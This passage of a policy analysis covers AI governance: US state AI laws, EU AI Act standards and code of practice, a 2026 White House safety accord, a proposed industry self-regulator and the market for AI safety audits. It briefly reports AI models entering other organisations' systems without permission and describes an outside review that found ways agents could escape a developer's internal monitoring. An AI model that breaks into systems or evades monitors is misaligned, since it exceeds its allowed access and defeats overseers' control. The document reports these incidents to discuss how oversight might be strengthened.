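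Texas is less demanding. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, bans developing AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawful discrimination. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile of the AI RMF or another nationally or internationally recognised risk management framework. The act does not name ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard would presumably qualify.

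Because the AI RMF is so flexible, it is unclear what substantial compliance with it means, and a company could do relatively little and still argue that it complied. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 would be simpler to present in court, so companies might choose that standard even if they prefer NIST's text.

Colorado's original AI act, from 2024, required companies that used high-risk systems to run a risk management programme, and named the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as standards for judging whether the programme was reasonable. A company that found and corrected a violation also had a defence if it followed either framework or a comparable one.

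Colorado's legislators delayed these duties and then replaced the act in 2026 before companies had to comply. The new act mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones and offer human review. It drops the compulsory risk management programme, so the two frameworks lost that role, though no rival framework replaced them. A framework that gains users because of a law can lose them when legislators remove the duty it supported.

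### Europe writes its own quality standard

The EU AI Act offers a stronger reward for following a standard, the presumption of conformity. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, then checks that it fits the law. The presumption applies once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. European drafters began a new standard to support this requirement, prEN 18286 (the prefix marks a draft European standard), although ISO/IEC 42001 seemed a natural choice because it was international, already available and open to certification.

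ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act address different risks. The ISO standard helps an organisation pursue its own objectives responsibly and lets it decide which risks to accept. The AI Act is largely a product safety law, so its duties apply to each high-risk system and concern people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and discovers that the software treats older applicants unfairly. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company has to assess the effect on those applicants, but it could in principle accept the remaining risk, document its reasons and keep its certificate. The AI Act's legal requirements apply however much risk the company is willing to accept.

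The draft standard prEN 18286 follows the list in Article 17 of the EU AI Act. A provider needs a strategy for complying with the law and procedures for design, testing, data management and risk management. It must also monitor its systems after sale, report serious incidents and assign responsibility for all of this. A provider must meet these legal duties even if its own risk assessment finds them unnecessary, whereas it can omit controls in ISO/IEC 42001's annex on that basis.

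This makes prEN 18286 stricter, but it is still mainly a process standard. Other European drafts cover areas such as accuracy, robustness, datasets and cybersecurity, and they will largely determine whether the set as a whole constrains AI systems. An existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should save a company some work, but it does not give the company the legal presumption.

The Commission originally wanted the European AI standards by April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC didn't open prEN 18286 to public comment until October. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as hiring tools, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. An outside deadline can break a committee's deadlock, but members have much less reason to hurry if the deadline moves when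 they are late.

### The EU code keeps a stop condition

Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to the public. The Commission published the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Independent experts had drafted it over several rounds, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners.

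The safety and security chapter became shorter during drafting. The March 2025 draft had sixteen safety commitments and the final chapter has ten, partly because the drafters merged some of them. The list of risks that every signatory must assess also narrowed. An earlier draft included large-scale discrimination, but the March draft made assessing it optional. The final chapter names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

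The final chapter contains a stop condition. A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them to an acceptable level, for example by restricting the model, withholding it from the market or recalling it. Unlike New York's original ban, this condition also covers development.

The code keeps the duty to stop, but each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and so decides when the duty applies, as companies did under the Seoul pledge. The code limits this freedom somewhat by requiring measurable risk tiers. Signatories also normally have to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

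Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the AI Act. A company that refuses still has the same legal duties under the act and must show compliance in another way.

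### Verification or existing practice

Legislators may have kept the features that outsiders could verify, or the ones that developers had already adopted. Either could explain these results. The legislative findings in California and New York support the second explanation, since they state that major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice". But published frameworks are also easy to verify, so their survival fits both explanations, and other clauses are more useful for deciding between them.

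| Clause | Easy to verify? | Already common among developers? | Result in the state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Yes | Yes | Kept in all three states |
| Report incidents to the state by a deadline | Mostly | No | Kept in all three |
| Have an independent audit every year | Yes | No | Dropped in California and New York, adopted in Illinois |
| Write protocols that outsiders can check | Yes | No | Dropped in California and New York |
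| State conditions for halting release | Often not | Yes, in nine of METR's twelve frameworks | Not on the lists in California or New York |
| Ban releases at unreasonable risk | No | No | Dropped in California and New York |

The inclusion of incident reporting suggests that legislators kept duties that outsiders could verify, because developers had no established practice of reporting to a state within a fixed time. The omission of halting conditions also supports this explanation, since most developers already had some. But the loss of audits and checkable protocols suggests that legislators kept what developers already did. If they had mainly wanted duties that outsiders could verify, they would probably not have deleted the clauses that made verification possible.

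Neither explanation fits every clause, and opposition from developers probably explains more than either. The California committee attributed the cuts it listed to opponents' concerns, and Andrews gave a similar account of New York. Incident reports may have survived because the narrower definition made them rare and inexpensive. To test this, researchers would need to know how strongly companies opposed each clause before the vote. Otherwise, they could easily assume that companies fought hardest against whatever was dropped. The states also copied from one another, so their laws are not three independent tests.

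The European code includes a condition for halting, although such conditions are no easier to verify in Europe and many of the same developers were involved. The difference from California may lie in what happened if the parties could not agree. The AI Act already required developers to reduce systemic risks, so a company that rejected the code would still have that duty but lose a convenient way to show compliance. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's developers had no similar state duty, so opponents of a strict clause had much more to gain by holding out.

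## Industry accords and the market for AI safety audits

Of the three state laws on advanced AI, only Illinois's will require developers to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028. Six American companies have promised the White House that they will hire one by the end of 2026, but they have not agreed on what the auditor should check. Accountants, certification bodies, an insurance start-up, a stock exchange and specialist AI testers all offer possible answers. None has prevailed yet, but some already have the advantages that decided earlier contests between standards.

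### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now owned by SpaceX) signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own safety frameworks, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that developers of advanced models should establish. The two parts of the first layer belong to different classes of requirement.

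| Layer | What companies should do | Class | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Specified controls, in loose terms | Which controls, and how well they must work |
| 1 | Ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways | Risk limit | How anyone would test it |
| 2 | Have an internal team check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Governance | The team's size and powers |
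| 3 | Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Governance | Who qualifies, and what they may see |
| 4 | Have an independent board committee receive reports and ensure that problems are fixed | Governance | Whether it must ever stop a release |

The clause on hacking is the most substantive. Taken literally, it sets an absolute limit, and some signatories had already failed to meet it. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. But the accord attaches no test or penalty to the clause, so another incident would embarrass a company without leading to any formal consequences.

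The accord has no stop condition. It also doesn't require companies to publish anything, since the auditors and the internal teams report to the company's own board. Some boards may have little independence. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can decide who sits on the committee that oversees the company he runs.

These layers closely resemble what American public companies already have for their accounts: internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who now helps to run the government's working group on the accord, knows that system well because he used to head the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market. But the accord lacks the detailed common standards that financial auditors apply and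 the public board that has inspected their work since 2002. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

The accord is newer and more prominent than the Seoul pledge, but it contains nothing like the promise to stop that five of the six companies made in that pledge. The Seoul pledge still stands, so those companies have not formally withdrawn their promise. The accord is firmer about outside checks, because the Seoul text only asked companies to explain how, if at all, outsiders were involved in assessing risks.

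This is roughly what bargaining models predict when every party has to accept the text. Anthropic's Amodei had been the most vocal advocate of slowing the development of advanced models, yet he signed an accord that contains no commitment to do so. The companies' vetoes may not explain the omission, however. Trump, who was also a party to the accord, opposed new AI safety rules, so the stop condition might have been missing even if all six companies had wanted one.

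### A moral obligation with dates

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced a way to enforce it. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers. California might have more power over the promises than the White House. If a large developer copies its accord controls into the framework it must publish under SB 53, the state can seek a fine when the company doesn't follow them.

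Critics focused on who would judge the companies. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can impose sanctions. Supporters presented the accord as a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start", and according to the accord's text, the measures may eventually belong in law.

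The government has since become a little more involved. In October a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Clayton, adopted its charter and began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one member is building a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and similar problems. That would partly answer Görgen's complaint. But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, so a company that ignored the accord faced no obvious penalty.

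On 3 December the task force met the six companies, which agreed on the first deadlines. Stan (2026) gives the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes much of the White House's wording.

| Deadline | Commitment | Class | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team | Governance | Agreed |
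| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Governance | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls | Disclosure | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Governance, unless the standards contain limits | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Governance | "Will aim to" |

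An outsider with access to the companies' records could check every item in a few minutes. For instance, a signed contract would show that a company had hired an auditor. The accord sets no deadline for finishing the audit and includes no commitment to publish the result. So its first dated version consists of the parts that are easiest to audit, while the limit on hacking has become a goal for each company to work towards through its own plan.

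The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor could use that month to argue for demanding standards, or could accept whatever the client writes. Accepting the client's standards would repeat the weakness of SAS 70, which let audited companies write their own objectives.

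The January standards will therefore be more informative than the December appointments. A standard such as "no agent may reach the internet from a test environment without a person's approval" would be substantive and easy to check, while one such as "the company will maintain appropriate controls over test environments" would lack substance and be hard to check. Officials will have less than two weeks after the January deadline to compare the standards, because the task force's 120 days end on about 12 February.

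### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, possibly through a permanent body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. A federal version stalled, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to create one themselves. The White House AI task force could help them. Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

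The model for the authority is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Its members fund it and people from the industry help run it, but it depends heavily on the law.

| | FINRA | An AI authority without a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost every broker that deals with the public | Voluntary; a company can stay out or leave |
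| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and expulsion, which ends a broker's business with the public | Only what members accept by contract; an expelled developer can keep selling |
| Government supervision | The SEC approves most rules and can overturn penalties | None, unless an agency takes on the task |
| Governing board | More public than industry members | Whatever the founders choose |

Membership in FINRA's predecessor was also voluntary at first, under a 1938 federal law. But the organization could require members to treat outside brokers like ordinary customers, without the discounts members gave one another, so staying out was expensive. In the 1960s the SEC began to regulate the remaining outsiders directly, and in 1983 Congress made membership compulsory. The system never depended mainly on brokers' goodwill. An AI authority could try to create a similar incentive to join if, say,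 insurers or large customers gave its members better terms.

FINRA can impose large penalties. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, roughly 7% of the company's revenue in the previous year, for harming customers through outages and misleading information. SB 53, by comparison, caps penalties at $1 million. Members of a private AI authority could in principle agree to penalties on FINRA's scale, but a company facing one could leave the authority.

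The case for a self-regulator rests mostly on expertise. Trump argued that outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models, and developers' own staff probably understand them best. A private body could also change a test within weeks, whereas the European standards for high-risk AI have taken years. Anthropic said it dropped its unilateral pause commitment because a developer that paused alone could lose its place to competitors. A self-regulator might solve this problem by requiring all the leading developers to delay in the same circumstances.

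Critics can point to FINRA's failure to catch Bernard Madoff, who had held senior positions in its predecessor and ran an enormous fraud for years from a firm it examined. The fraud was in Madoff's advisory business, which lay outside FINRA's jurisdiction. An AI authority that inspected only released models would similarly miss those that companies use internally. The large companies that founded it could also write rules that they already meet and that smaller rivals can't afford. And a few leading companies can't impose a pause on developers that never join.

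Antitrust law also makes some requirements riskier to adopt than others. Competitors can usually agree on how to record tests without much legal risk, but if they agree to hold back products, a customer or rival may accuse them of restricting competition. Close supervision by the SEC protects much of what brokers decide collectively from antitrust claims, but a purely private AI authority would lack that protection. Its lawyers would therefore be more comfortable with process requirements than with a joint stop condition, whatever its members thought about safety.

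If Congress made membership of an AI authority compulsory, a government agency would probably need the power to overrule that authority. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokers, probably could not expel a broker through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI authority without a supervisor like the SEC would have more in common with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme without outside checks, than with FINRA.

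### Three ways to buy an audit

The authority is still a plan, but companies can already buy audits. The AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, and AIUC, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, have joined to pair a SOC 2 report with a certificate under AIUC's standard, AIUC-1. AIUC-1 adds quarterly technical tests of AI agents, such as trying to make a customer-service agent reveal private data.

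Frequent testing matters because agents change often. Suppose an update introduces a flaw at a random point in the year, and the next test is certain to find it. With annual tests the flaw lasts six months on average, and with quarterly tests about six weeks. If each test has only a 50% chance of finding it, the averages rise to 18 months and four and a half months. Repeating a weak test partly makes up for its weakness, but it can't reveal a danger that the test doesn't cover.

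AIUC also has a financial reason to be strict that most certifiers lack. If it certifies and insures dangerous agents, its insurance business will lose money on claims. This brings AIUC-1 closer to the card industry's standard, where organisations that bear losses help set the rules. But the incentive is limited because insurance policies cap payouts. If a policy pays at most $10 million and an accident causes $5 billion of harm, the insurer bears 0.2% of it. Insurers will therefore care much more about frequent, moderate losses than about catastrophes.

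ISO/IEC 42001, the more established product, covers the management system and not the model. Anthropic has held a certificate since January 2025. Later break-ins by its models don't contradict that certificate, just as the Blaster worm didn't contradict the one for Windows 2000. But they show that an outsider can infer little from Anthropic's certificate about what a model will do.

The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange that opened in 2020, has proposed a listing rule instead. An exchange can refuse to list a company that doesn't meet its conditions, which is a much heavier penalty than losing a certificate. The exchange would need the SEC's approval to adopt such a rule.

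| | SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Listing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | The AICPA for SOC 2, AIUC for AIUC-1 | International committees of experts | The exchange, with the SEC's approval |
| Who picks and pays the auditor | The company | The company | Probably the company, through its board, as with financial audits |
| What the auditor tests | Controls, plus the behaviour of agents every quarter | The management system | Whatever kind of audit the rule accepts |
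| What failure can cost | A critical report or the certificate, and perhaps sales | The certificate, and perhaps sales | The listing |

A developer that disliked a listing rule could avoid it by listing on Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange, both of which are far larger. In 2003 the SEC stopped companies from avoiding independent audit committees this way by ordering every American exchange to require them. A small exchange's rule could serve as a draft for a similar SEC order, but by itself it would mostly attract companies that were willing to be audited anyway.

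All three products leave, or probably leave, the choice of auditor to the company. Gujarat's pollution auditors misreported many readings under the same arrangement. Quarterly technical tests reduce the risk of misreporting only if someone else can repeat them and compare the results.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

The accord calls for an independent auditor but doesn't define "independent" or specify what qualifications the auditor needs. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, because two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. For example, an evaluator might have helped design the controls it is reviewing, or might agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent review of the auditors' own work.

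Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so the company would benefit from rules that required accreditation. A second commentary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), makes a similar plea and openly acknowledges the commercial benefit, saying that rules would protect careful auditors from "being undercut by those who don't" do the work properly. Even so, the omission is plain from the accord's commitments, and the SOC 2 market has already shown what can happen when customers treat every report alike. The auditors' commercial interest is a good reason to look closely at the remedy, though. If "qualified" came to mean "accredited under an existing audit standard", established firms would gain an advantage over research groups that know more about models.

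It is hard to find an AI safety auditor that is both expert and independent. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance firms know how to examine controls and evidence, but that neither skill is enough alone. A large audit firm can afford to lose one AI client, but it may have few people who can tell whether a model is hiding an ability. A specialist testing firm may have those people but only a few possible customers, all of them AI developers. A team that earned all its revenue from AI developers would not qualify under Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers.

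The six companies gave themselves four weeks to choose auditors. That is enough time to sign a contract with a firm they already use, but hardly enough to invite bids, check for conflicts of interest and negotiate access to unreleased models. The deadline therefore favours firms that already work for the companies, which may also have the most to lose by writing an unwelcome report.

### Signed opinions and open-ended inspections

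An attestation and an inspection can reach different conclusions about the same company. Suppose a developer states that software reviews everything its AI agents do on 20 listed internal systems. An auditor attesting to that claim would sample the agents' actions, confirm that the software had reviewed them, and sign a clean opinion. An inspector would also ask whether the agents could reach systems not on the list, or disguise what they were doing on the listed ones.

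METR carried out the second kind of review at OpenAI, and in October 2026 it reported on the company's system for monitoring its own agents. The reviewers had access inside the company, looked for ways an agent could escape monitoring, and found several. OpenAI later extended its monitoring. An attestation might have missed these gaps, because the company's claims could hardly have included weaknesses it didn't know about.

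Open-ended work is hard to standardize because its result depends on the skill of a few people, and a second team might find different problems or none. It also has no obvious pass mark. If inspectors find five weaknesses at one developer and two at another, the second may be safer or may have given them less access. A regulator deciding whether to accept another country's review would find the signed opinion much easier to use, as governments did under the Common Criteria.

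The two methods can support each other if someone turns inspectors' discoveries into tests for auditors. Once an inspector has found a way around a monitoring system, any competent auditor can try it at other companies, so a requirement to block it is both substantive and auditable. This works only if developers let inspectors publish enough detail and someone updates the list of tests quickly. The card industry took almost seven years to make such an update for website scripts, and AI systems change much faster than payment pages.

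### Who is well placed

The AICPA and ISO have the strongest position in the ordinary business market. Many software suppliers already have an AICPA SOC 2 report, their customers know to ask for one, and an auditor already doing that work can add AI tests at modest cost. ISO/IEC 42001 is recognized internationally, and both standards can gain users even if they aren't the best measure of safety.

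The market for auditing the six signatories is different because it is so small. Each company can negotiate its own arrangement, and neither network effects nor a long run of small adopters will determine which standards prevail. The companies have the main advantage because they write the standards, choose the auditors and control access to the models. Most of the people a careless audit would harm have no say in the choice and, unlike the card brands, no way to punish a failure.

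Some signatories might still choose demanding auditors. Lerner and Tirole's model predicts this for sellers that buyers distrust, and a series of break-ins gives buyers good reason for distrust. OpenAI's decision to let METR look for embarrassing gaps is consistent with that prediction. But if the companies announce only that they have hired an auditor, as the December deadline allows, they will get the same credit for hiring a lenient firm as a strict one.

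The auditors they choose will also start work before Illinois's compulsory audits begin in January 2028. By then, a firm hired in December 2026 could have a year of experience, a set of procedures and six well-known clients. Regulators often find it simpler to accept an existing practice than to invent a new one. A weak form of audit could therefore become the legal norm mainly because it came first, unless Illinois strictly enforces its rules on auditors' access from the start.

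The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, plans to develop technical practices that could become better standards. It has technical staff and doesn't depend on developers' fees, a combination that private auditors will find hard to match. It already gives away the software it uses to run model evaluations, so other testers can repeat its methods. But it cannot make an American company adopt a practice. The AICPA, the proposed authority or a legislature would have to write the practice into its own standards or laws, and any of them could make it either compulsory or just something to consider.
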